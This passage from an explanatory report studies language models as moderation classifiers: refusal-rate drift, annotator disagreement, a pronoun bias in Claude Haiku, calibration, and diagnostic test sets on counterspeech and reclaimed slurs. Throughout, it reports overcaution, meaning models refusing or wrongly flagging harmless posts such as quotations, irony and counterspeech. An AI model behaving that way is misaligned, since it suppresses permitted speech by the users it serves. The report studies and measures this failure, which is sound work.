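Other changes are harder to interpret. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Each topic has about ten pages, so the increases amount to roughly four pages and two pages. The August 18 run of GPT-4.1 was also incomplete.

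To check whether the abortion results were due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task in other ways the remaining 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular runs. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two single runs will give different results 37.5% of the time, even if the model has not changed. If a monitoring system sends each text only once, its users can easily mistake this variation for a new policy.

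Counting refusals can also miss changes in what a model says. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan in English. In April, it responded with different text that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, which a refusal count would record as an improvement.

### What an operator can do

The simplest protection against changes in a model is to keep using the same version. Names such as OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" point to whichever version is current. A dated version is safer, and a downloaded open model is safer still, because the supplier can't alter it. But a fixed model keeps its errors and won't learn new slang. Suppliers also withdraw old versions and whole services, as Google is doing with Perspective.

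An operator should therefore rerun a labeled test set on a schedule and before every upgrade. Running Gemini 3.5 Flash once over ModerationBench's 4,000 posts with a written policy cost at most $49. The set should contain many borderline posts, because verdicts on clear cases rarely change, and the model should judge each post several times. Random posts alone are a poor choice because a thousand from Bluesky would include only about 24 violations, so a fall in recall from 67% to 50% would add only about four missed posts. A test set also can't detect failures on kinds of posts it doesn't contain, and the operator has to relabel it whenever the policy changes.

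Taking the majority of several runs reduces the element of luck. Suppose that a model flags a certain post in 75% of runs:

chance of a flag from the majority of three runs = 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

If a model flags a post with probability 0.75 on each independent run, a majority vote over five runs flags it with probability of about 0.90. The extra runs help if the post breaks the policy, but they make wrongful removal more likely if the post is allowed, because voting only strengthens the model's existing tendency.

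A vote among different models can correct errors that only one of them makes, but not the ones they share. Their disagreements are useful for choosing posts for human review, though the reviewers may also disagree, as they did on the Bluesky posts that Gemma and Qwen labeled differently.

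## Comparisons with human annotators who disagree

Careful human reviewers also disagree about some posts, which makes accuracy harder to interpret when a human label is treated as the right answer. Suppose five raters vote on whether each post is offensive, and the majority vote becomes the label. A classifier that contradicts all five raters on a post is then charged with one error, the same as a classifier that sides with two raters against three.

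Chance also affects the label on the post that split raters 3 to 2. If 60% of all possible raters would call it offensive, a new panel of five would reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time.

### Who the raters are

Toxicity ratings depend on the raters' beliefs as well as on the text. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed this in two online studies, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022). In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

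The same research produced a set of 627 tweets, each rated for hate speech on a scale of 1 to 5 by an average of five or six people. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that the raters were unanimous on only 1.9% of these tweets. On 63%, no rating received more than half of the votes. People would agree more often on a yes-or-no question, but a majority label would still hide a lot of disagreement.

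DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, has much larger panels. In one part, 123 people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With that many votes, researchers can check whether disagreement reflects differences between groups, which they can't do with only five.

### The Civil Comments study

Civil Comments is an archive of comments from news sites, with votes from paid online crowd raters. Yue used it to compare seven language models with these raters. Most comments have four raters, and a comment gets the gold label "toxic" even if they split 2 to 2. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled all 1.25 million comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled a sample from 5% of the articles.

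The study compares Haiku with a single human rater, who is drawn at random from those who rated a comment and scored against the majority of the others. Haiku caught 65% of the toxic comments and the single rater caught 60%. But Haiku wrongly flagged 19% of the non-toxic comments, compared with 6.5% for the single rater. These rates imply that the majority agreed with about 22% of Haiku's flags and roughly 40% of the single rater's, so a person working alone would also look like a poor classifier by this standard.

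Haiku's mistakes followed a pattern that the single rater's mostly did not. The more often a harmless comment said "you", "your" or a similar word, the more likely Haiku was to call it toxic:

| Labeler | Non-toxic comments flagged, no "you" | Non-toxic comments flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, an older toxicity classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
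| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Comments that address someone directly may be ruder in ways that a majority vote misses. To check this, Yue looked only at comments that no rater had labeled as toxic or given a related label, such as insult. Haiku's rate of wrong flags still rose from 8.3% to 42.9% when comments addressed someone directly.

Yue then tested whether the pronoun itself was responsible. A program rewrote 24,116 comments in the third person, changing "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their", and the models labeled both versions in the same shuffled batches. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the version with "they". Its flag rate on harmless comments fell by 4.8 percentage points when the program changed one word and by 12 points when it changed four or more. Changing "they" to "you" raised Haiku's flag rate on clearly harmless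 comments by about 5 points.

The pronoun therefore causes some of the wrong flags, but probably fewer than the table suggests. Haiku's rates for comments with no "you" and with four or more differ by 39 points, and the rewrite removed only 12 of those points. Much of the rest may come from disagreement, sarcasm or other things that accompany direct address. No human rated the edited comments, so some may really have become milder, since an insult arguably does more harm when its target is the person reading it.

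All seven models showed the bias. Even when Yue set each model to flag about as many comments as the crowd did, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four such words as one with none. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, Haiku also flagged harmless comments with "you" 11 to 28 percentage points more often than other harmless comments when the question was about toxicity in general. The gap was 3 to 8 points when the question defined the violation that each forum's raters had looked for, such as hate speech or a personal attack. Some of that reduction is expected, because a rude comment can be toxic without being hate speech, but a specific definition still seems to limit the bias without removing it.

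### Why kappa missed the bias

The bias distorts how toxicity appears to change as a conversation continues. Second-person words appear in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies under the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points under Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns removed two thirds of this false rise. A platform that used Haiku's labels might conclude that its discussions become more toxic as they go on, and restrict long threads unnecessarily.

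Haiku's kappa with the crowd was 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the single rater. An ordinary check would therefore have shown that Haiku agreed with the crowd less than the single rater did, but not where in a conversation its errors occurred. Kappa is calculated only from the numbers of toxic comments caught and missed and harmless comments flagged and passed, so it would have been the same if Haiku's wrong flags had all been on opening comments instead of replies.

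Yue proves that even a labeler that flagged as many comments as the crowd and had a kappa of 0.9 could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Choosing a prompt by its kappa can also make the result less accurate. Adding eight labeled examples to the prompt raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the false rise. Adding a note that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the false rise.

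The crowd's labels have their own weakness because the raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Other researchers had new raters judge some of the replies with the earlier comment shown. Of the 9,903 replies that Yue could use, these raters called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Haiku did not become similarly lenient. It flagged 31% of replies when shown the earlier comment, compared with 22% of all comments when shown them alone.

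Missing labels led to the loss of too few comments to explain the findings. Sonnet sometimes gave no usable answer, mostly because it began an explanation and ran out of tokens. This happened for 0.08% of comments shown alone and 0.31% of those shown with the earlier comment. Because the study needed complete threads, Yue dropped every thread with a missing label from the 5% sample. This removed 198 threads and 3.6% of the comments, many more than had missing labels. In the dropped threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest of the sample.

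### When disagreement means ambiguity

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) interpret disagreement between models and people very differently. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all PhD students, independently applied the same written instructions, known as a codebook. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have taken part.

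Most of the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. In the seven studies where the humans were more consistent, their agreement averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

To see where the disagreements fell, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human at a time. They called a text clear if the other two humans agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, then compared the models with the person they had set aside:

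| Studies | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with more consistent humans | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven with less consistent humans | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Because there are only two possible labels, when two humans disagree, the third must agree with one of them, so the third human's label is always the majority label. The 0.66 therefore means that the models chose the majority label on about two thirds of the texts that split the humans 2 to 1, and a fourth human might do no better.

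Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules. Their best evidence comes from rewriting one codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

The texts were political speeches, documents and similar material, so these figures can't be used as estimates for moderation. The comparison may also favor the models, because one of the thirteen, GPT-5.5, helped draft the codebooks. This is less of a concern because Nakamura and colleagues got similar results with three detailed codebooks that other researchers wrote.

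The two studies are compatible. Agreement rates like those in Nakamura and colleagues' study don't show whether a model's errors share a feature, so they could hide a bias like the one Yue found. Some of the gap between Haiku's 22% and the crowd's 7.6% could also reflect a vague definition of toxicity. Ambiguity is the better explanation when a model's errors fall on texts that also divide people, especially if a clearer rule makes the model and the people all agree more. If the model errs on texts that people judge unanimously, and its errors follow some feature of the wording, bias is the better explanation.

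A platform can check whether a model wrongly flags posts for features such as direct address, a particular dialect or the name of a group. It can have several trained reviewers label a sample, take the posts that all of them allow, and compare the model's flag rates for posts with and without each feature. To check whether reviewers disagree because a rule is unclear, it can clarify the rule and ask them to vote again on the posts that divided them.

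### Accuracy and confidence on contested posts

A classifier that can't settle a contested post would still be useful if it could identify the post as contested. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this on 10,753 tweets, each with five votes on whether it was offensive. The raters voted carefully; when other researchers reviewed 2,570 of the contested tweets, they found labeling errors in only 12. Raters split, for example, on "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", which three of the five called inoffensive.

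The twelve models tested, from the generation of GPT-4o, received no examples. The table adds a human comparison, the accuracy of one of the five raters chosen at random:

| Vote | Tweets | GPT-4o's accuracy | A random rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4,535 | 94% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 3,156 | 81% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 3,062 | 60% | 60% |

Lu, Ma and colleagues treat the low accuracy on 3-to-2 tweets as a failure to resolve subjective cases, but a rater picked at random from the panel would do no better. Someone from outside the panel would probably do slightly worse, because the panel member's own vote helped form the majority. GPT-4o's errors on the unanimous tweets, about 270 in total, are more worrying because each one contradicted all five raters.

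The models leaned towards flagging. When three of the five raters (60%) called a tweet inoffensive, the models agreed with that majority only 46% of the time.

Their confidence was also too high. Lu, Ma and colleagues ran each model five times with increasing amounts of randomness, then compared the share of "offensive" verdicts with the share of "offensive" votes:

error = average of (share of raters who said "offensive" − share of runs that said "offensive")²

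On tweets that split annotators 3 to 2, a model that split its verdicts evenly would have an error of 0.01. A model that gave the same verdict in all five runs and was right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.24. GPT-4o's error was 0.19, much closer to the second figure. Its error on unanimous tweets was 0.05.

This measures how stable the verdicts are, which is only one way to look for uncertainty. Nobody prompted the models to predict how people would vote. A model could label a tweet offensive in every run and still correctly predict that two raters in five would object.

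Training can reduce the problem, but with a trade-off between error and accuracy. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which introduced these tweets, found that contested examples still help to train classifiers, so the votes on them are not random. When Lu, Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on tweets with 3-to-2 votes, its error on such tweets fell from 0.23 to 0.17, but its accuracy on them rose only from 54% to 56%. Training on all three kinds of vote raised that accuracy to 64%, but the error was 0.22. This training also used three times as many examples, so the variety of votes may not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

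### The conformal method

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. On a platform, it could work like this:

1. Reviewers label a set of posts that the model has not trained on, called the calibration set.
2. A program gives each of these posts a non-conformity score, which is high when the model gave the reviewer's label a low probability.
3. The platform finds the threshold that 90% of the scores stay below.
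4. For each new post, the program calculates the score that every possible label would have, and keeps the labels below the threshold.

If both "violation" and "no violation" remain, the post goes to a person. As long as new posts resemble the calibration set, the remaining labels will include the reviewer's label about 90% of the time, even if the model is overconfident. The 90% figure is an average over all posts, so the rate could be much lower for contested ones.

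Lai and colleagues use the scores but don't build these sets. They calculate a score for every rating that a human gave:

score = [(1 − probability of the human's rating)² + sum of the squared probabilities of the other ratings] ÷ number of possible ratings

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the ratings "acceptable", "borderline" and "hateful". Its score against an annotator who chose "acceptable" would be (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.05. Against an annotator who chose "hateful", it would be (0.81 + 0.49 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or about 0.45. Each vote is scored separately, so the method doesn't require a majority label.

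Lai and colleagues call a model's rating a ghost prediction when it matches none of the human ratings for that post. They summarize the model's scores on these posts by their three quartiles and call the result the ghost annotator. They then summarize each human rater's scores the same way and measure which raters most resemble the ghost annotator.

The four models had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their uncertainty generally increased as the raters disagreed more, so they picked up some sign that a post was contested. Similarly, Lu, Ma and colleagues found that their models' verdicts varied more on contested tweets, though not enough to match the human votes. But Lai and colleagues' larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in their ghost predictions, the verdicts that no human rater shared. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers could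 miss these cases.

Lai and colleagues also report that the models consistently resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa least and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most. They suggest that a bias in the training data shared by these models causes this, but the evidence is weak. The pattern was nearly identical for all four models when the ghost came from any of three other datasets, but it varied by model when the ghost and the human raters came from the same dataset. With only three numbers per rater, the method itself could have produced the similarity.

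### Larger models on contested questions

Larger models may not be better at reflecting human disagreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested six models on 300 posts about a German state election, all of which TikTok had removed. People largely agreed on whether a post was political (an alpha of 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48).

On the political question, the largest models matched or beat the smaller ones. On intolerance, the medium-sized models came closest to the share of people who said yes. The Brier score measures this gap, and lower is better:

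| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.37 (4B) | 0.17 (12B) | 0.31 (27B) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 0.23 (3B) | 0.12 (7B) | 0.20 (72B) |

Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions makes models too confident on such questions, but they didn't test versions without that training. A model could also get a good Brier score by nearly always answering "no" if raters rejected the "intolerant" label for most posts. On the other two contested questions, both about entertainment, the largest Qwen model did best. The results therefore show only that larger models don't always do better, not that medium-sized models are better in general.

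Lu, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion version by 10.6 points of F1 on tweets where the annotators all agreed, but by only 3.1 points on tweets where they split 3 to 2. No classifier can be very accurate on labels that another panel might reverse, so a larger model has less room to improve on the split tweets.

### What a classifier should predict

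Researchers disagree about what the right answer is for a contested post. Most benchmarks treat the majority label as the single correct answer, and models often reproduce average human opinion fairly well. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.85 between model and human labels on several datasets of offensive language. But the majority label depends on who is on the panel. If most annotators read an African American dialect as hostile, a classifier that matches their labels perfectly will flag harmless posts by people who speak it.

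Others want a classifier to predict the **distribution of views**. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to give the majority's label with a confidence that matches the vote. One part of the reward in this training is:

reward = 1 − |the model's probability of "offensive" − the share of raters who said "offensive"|

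For a tweet that three of five raters called offensive, the answer "offensive, 95% sure" scores 0.65, and "offensive, 60% sure" scores the full 1. "Not offensive, 55% sure" scores 0.85, because it implies a 45% chance of "offensive", which is closer to the raters' 60% than 95% is. Lu, Ji and colleagues report that their method reduces overconfidence on contested texts without harming accuracy.

A model that predicts how annotators would vote would help a platform find the posts that need a second opinion. The platform would still have to decide whether a 60% vote is enough to remove a post, and whose votes to count. Some annotators in the minority may also have misread the rule, and an accurate prediction of the vote would include their mistakes.

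The remaining option is the **policy author's reading**, under which raters should apply the rule as its author intended, whatever they personally find offensive. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) follows this approach, using set criteria to rate intent and aggression separately. It found that language models given clear criteria and a few examples could identify labeling errors in casual and non-mainstream English. It also acknowledges that outsiders can misread what members of a group say to one another, a problem that better instructions may not fix.

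This is the best target for a platform that enforces written rules. A user who appeals a removal wants to know whether the post broke the rule, not whether a few annotators personally objected to it. Disagreement also becomes useful, because a post that divides trained reviewers may reveal a gap in the policy. The drawback is that one author's values then apply to everyone, so the platform should still check whose posts the rule removes.

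Clearer rules won't settle every case. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for their test, human agreement was still only 0.64. They recommend reporting a range when some texts have more than one defensible label. If 250 of 10,000 posts clearly break a policy and another 300 could reasonably be labeled either way, the base rate is between 2.5% and 5.5%.

The right target also depends on the wording of the rule. Perspective defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether a comment fits that definition depends on how readers are likely to react, so the distribution of their reactions is the best evidence. But if a rule bans threats and makes an exception for quoting them, the majority is wrong when three of five raters overlook the exception and vote to remove a post in which a victim quotes a threat.

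## Test sets of quotation, irony, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Some posts mislead classifiers even though people who know the context mostly agree about them. They differ from contested posts, which divide even well-informed readers. Suppose that a forum bans attacks on people for their nationality, and that "clogger" is an insult for Dutch people:

| Type | Invented post | Breaks the rule? |
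|---|---|---|
| Quoting abuse to report it | Someone wrote "Dutch people are vermin" on our door. Who do I call? | No |
| Irony | Sure, blame the Dutch. They probably invented rain, too. | No |
| Counterspeech, which answers hate | Stop calling Dutch people greedy. It's a lazy insult. | No |
| Reclaimed slur, which a group uses for itself | Proud clogger here! Who's coming to the cloggers' picnic? | No |
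| Profanity without hostility | These Dutch pancakes are so damn good. | No |
| Coded hostility | Funny how wallets go missing whenever the Rotterdam crowd is in town. | Yes |

A classifier that reacts mainly to words will tend to flag the first five posts and pass the last.

### How a diagnostic test set works

An ordinary benchmark gives one score for a mixture of posts, so a model can do well on it while misclassifying every quotation. A diagnostic test set groups its sentences by the feature they test and gives a separate score for each group. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known one for hate speech, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people from organizations that deal with online hate, and several complained that moderation systems flag users who quote abuse to condemn it.

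HateCheck has 18 types of hateful sentence and 11 types of harmless one. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A program generated most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five trained annotators labeled each sentence, and their agreement was 0.93 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The researchers dropped the few sentences that fewer than four annotators labeled as intended, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728. They also left out anything that depends on the surrounding thread, and they left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

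The pairs reveal classifiers that do well on hateful sentences because they flag too much, or on non-hateful ones because they flag too little. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, was right on 80% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, but it caught only 8% of the plainest expressions of hatred. Perspective caught 99% of those expressions but wrongly flagged 84% of the quotations.

### Using a slur and mentioning it

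Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, for example to object to what someone else said. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models make this distinction. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 8.9% of counterspeech against hate as hateful, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people but only 1% of those defending women.

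Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to err, although they should help a reader recognize a mention. It wrongly flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of the others. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only seven such replies, two of them wrongly flagged. On a larger set of replies to misinformation, the rates were 25% and 10%.

Small open models still have this problem. In a bachelor's thesis, Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, ran HateCheck on Llama 3 8B with seven different definitions of hate speech. The table compares the range of its accuracy with Perspective's accuracy in 2020:

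| Type of HateCheck sentence | Sentences | Perspective | Llama 3 8B, worst to best definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns hate by quoting it | 173 | 16% | 3% to 34% |
| Condemns hate by referring to it | 141 | 18% | 13% to 33% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 133 | 4% | 49% to 69% |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 28% | 38% to 65% |
| Profanity without hate | 100 | 98% | 80% to 95% |
| Implicit hate | 140 | 85% | 81% to 89% |

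The latest commercial models do far better. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol HateCheck's own definition, and it scored 0.976 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.974. Sol's score implies only 75 to 80 errors. Even if every error was a counterspeech sentence wrongly flagged as hateful, Sol would have classified about three quarters of the 314 counterspeech sentences correctly. The test set has too few reclaimed slurs for a similar guarantee, since Sol could have failed on nearly all 81 and still reached the same score.

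Wang and Song's test of four Chinese models also suggests that counterspeech is no longer the main weakness, since nearly all the sentences that all four misclassified were insults to targets outside HateCheck's protected groups. But HateCheck has been public for years, so recent models may have been trained on it, and its sentences average only nine words.

Real posts give a less encouraging picture. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models one narrow rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording, with exceptions for most mild, joking or quoted words. Another covered the author's harmful intent and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting. GPT-4.1 scored each post from 0 to 10 on six features, and a formula turned the scores into gold labels. For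 the intent rule, the formula was:

violation = harmful theme above 3, and approval above 3, and (approval − neutral or critical distance) above 2

A news report that quotes a threat might score 8 for its theme, 1 for approval and 9 for distance, so it would be allowed.

On news comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of the wording rule, but its accuracy was only 63%, mostly because of false positives. Under the intent rule, its accuracy was 91%, but it caught only 33% of the violations, and Gemini caught 25%. The models over-flagged rough wording and often missed hostility when the rule depended on what the author meant.

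The labels are approximate. Five people checked 200 examples and agreed with one another on intent only 71% of the time, although their majority vote matched the formula's label on 84% of the examples. Some of the missed violations may therefore be posts whose intent is unclear even to careful readers.

### Irony, profanity and hate

HateCheck leaves out irony, so a model can score well on it and still misclassify ironic posts. All the models that Selvaganapathy and Nasim tested, including the "uncensored" ones, had critical failures on irony and similar language. Irony is hard to classify because a sincere attack and a parody of it can use the same words. A reader who knows the author's other posts may see the joke immediately, but a classifier usually receives only one post.

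Profanity is easier to isolate, since a researcher can add or remove a swear word without changing the rest of the sentence. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) did this with HateCheck sentences and four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding a general swear word to the end of harmless sentences greatly reduced accuracy, and more so for the larger models. Hiding the swear words in sentences that were profane but harmless raised accuracy, often to nearly 100%.

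These results seem to conflict with the table above, where even Perspective handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. They probably differ because HateCheck's profanity sentences, such as complaints about a bad day, don't mention a protected group, while most of the sentences to which Ye and colleagues added swear words do. The combination of a group's name and a swear word apparently misleads the models, so a post about "damn good Dutch pancakes" is a better test than one about a "damn late train".

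Hiding swear words also made the models miss more hate, but this is weaker evidence that they rely on profanity because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, removing a swear word can also remove the hateful meaning.

On real posts, current models also confuse offensive language with hate. Paschalides and colleagues used posts from Twitter and Gab that annotators had labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. GPT-6 Sol called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. When the models only had to separate hateful posts from all others, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. For Sol, the figures were 78% and 64%. The dataset's annotation instructions are unpublished, so the researchers had to give the models a definition from an earlier dataset. Some of these errors may come from differences between that definition and the annotators' instructions.

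### Reclaimed slurs

Knowing the context doesn't settle every case of reclaimed language. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women, and had members of the targeted communities label them. Agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women. The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider. Agreement was 0.18 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. In interviews, they described personal histories that led them to read the same word differently.

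Many reclaimed slurs therefore belong with the contested posts. HateCheck's annotators agreed more because its sentences were written to have a clear meaning and the doubtful ones were removed.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four chat models and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. Agreement with the community's majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly all the kappas were negative. WildGuard treated every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it for requests to chatbots. Neither the chat models nor the moderation systems were consistently better.

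The majority labels are an unreliable standard because the annotators agreed so little. The annotators also assumed that each post's author belonged to the community when judging whether a slur was reclaimed, while the basic prompt gave the models no surrounding context. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

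Few test sets of this kind exist outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), the ten-language version of HateCheck, omits reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents of the English ones.

### How definitions shift the errors

In Dragomir's thesis, Llama's overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% whichever definition the prompt contained. The types of error changed much more, as four of the seven definitions show:

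| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 8B: harmless flagged | Llama 3 8B: hate missed | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless flagged | Qwen 2.5 7B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, explicit abuse of a protected group | 43% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Restrictive, excludes references to hate | 36% | 7% | 23% | 7% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 32% | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 47% | 2% | 21% | 18% |

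The Croatian definition made Llama flag more and Qwen flag less. However, Dragomir scored the results for every definition against the same HateCheck labels, and the Croatian law covers only public incitement to violence or hatred. Some of the hate that Qwen was marked as missing may not have met that definition, in which case Qwen was following its instructions.

Paschalides and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven cheaper systems on four datasets. Most were "structured decision models", which choose one of the answers supplied to them. Adding the dataset's definition improved agreement with its labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons, reduced it in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. The definition could change many more verdicts than the net change in agreement suggests. On one dataset, it changed a small Qwen model's verdicts from wrong to right on 7% of the texts and from right to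 wrong on 14%.

This differs from the results on Bluesky posts, where detailed rules clearly helped. Those researchers labeled the posts by applying the policy, whereas the definitions here paraphrase documentation for labels that other people had already assigned. A better test would have people relabel the same texts under each definition.

### Whether context cures the errors

Giving the model an **explicit exception** has worked best, especially with examples. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. Wrong flags on counterspeech against hate fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. The instruction alone reduced wrong flags to 5.4%. Gligorić and colleagues warn that such an exception could let people disguise attacks as criticism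 of someone else's words.

Smaller models benefit less. The restrictive definition in Dragomir's thesis excludes references to hate, but it raised Llama's accuracy on quoted hate only from 3% to 22%. Qwen's best result was 47%.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a program would score by always answering "reclaimed". The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. The researchers attribute the gain to a general drop in flagging, though the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the exception may also have worked slightly as intended.

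They also gave the chat models definitions of reclaimed and hostile use. This helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and another small Llama model worse. The explanations changed in every case, because the models repeated words from the definitions even when they reached the opposite verdict. A moderator reading such an explanation could easily think the model had applied the definition more carefully than it had.

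Seeing the parent comment may help a model less than it helps people. In Yue's study, it made human raters far more lenient about replies but did not have a similar effect on Claude Haiku 5.5. If the parent is hateful, its wording may count against the person who objects to it.

**Information about the author's identity** has helped detectors little so far. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) gave a detector of reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish an estimate of whether each tweet's author was LGBTQ+. The detector did about as well as one without the estimate. But a language model had made the estimate from the tweet and the user's short biography, so it may have added little to what the tweet already showed. A reliable statement from the author might help more, although many people would have good reason not to give a platform this information.

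### Whether refusal training is the cause

The same kinds of words can trigger both refusals and wrong flags. Adding a swear word to the end of a harmless sentence makes chat models more likely to call it hateful, and adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of a harmless prompt makes them more likely to refuse it. Over-refusal tests show the same sensitivity to words such as "kill". Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT models often mistook corrections of vaccine misinformation for misinformation when the corrections contained terms such as "mRNA". They suggest that safety features against health disinformation may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

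Other evidence suggests that refusal training may not be the cause of these errors. Perspective and two research classifiers in the original HateCheck study had no refusal training, yet all three wrongly flagged most of the counterspeech. They could have learned to associate slurs and group names with hate from their training data alone, and chat models learn from similar text before any refusal training. The failures of "uncensored" models on irony also suggest that models can make that type of error without extensive safety training.

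Gligorić and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version they describe as lacking reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to teach refusals, among many other things. The chat version wrongly flagged less of the counterspeech against hate (11% versus 26%), but it also missed more hate (22% versus 13%), so it may simply have been less willing to flag anything. The sample was small, and the two versions may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that refusal training reduces the errors.

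Researchers could measure the effect directly by making two copies of a model that has had no refusal training. They would train one copy on ordinary conversations and the other on the same conversations plus refusals, then test both with the same policy and the same paired sentences. They would set the thresholds so that both copies caught the same share of hate. If the copy trained on refusals wrongly flagged more quotations, counterspeech and harmless profanity, refusal training would be the likely cause.

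## Audits and reports of moderation on live platforms

A test set measures how a classifier handles chosen sentences. On a live platform, thresholds, blocklists, human reviewers and appeals also affect what happens to a post, and outsiders see little of this process. They rely on researchers' test messages, companies' own figures, employees' accounts to journalists, and legally required disclosures. Much of this evidence concerns older classifiers, so it may not apply to chat models.

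### Five commercial services

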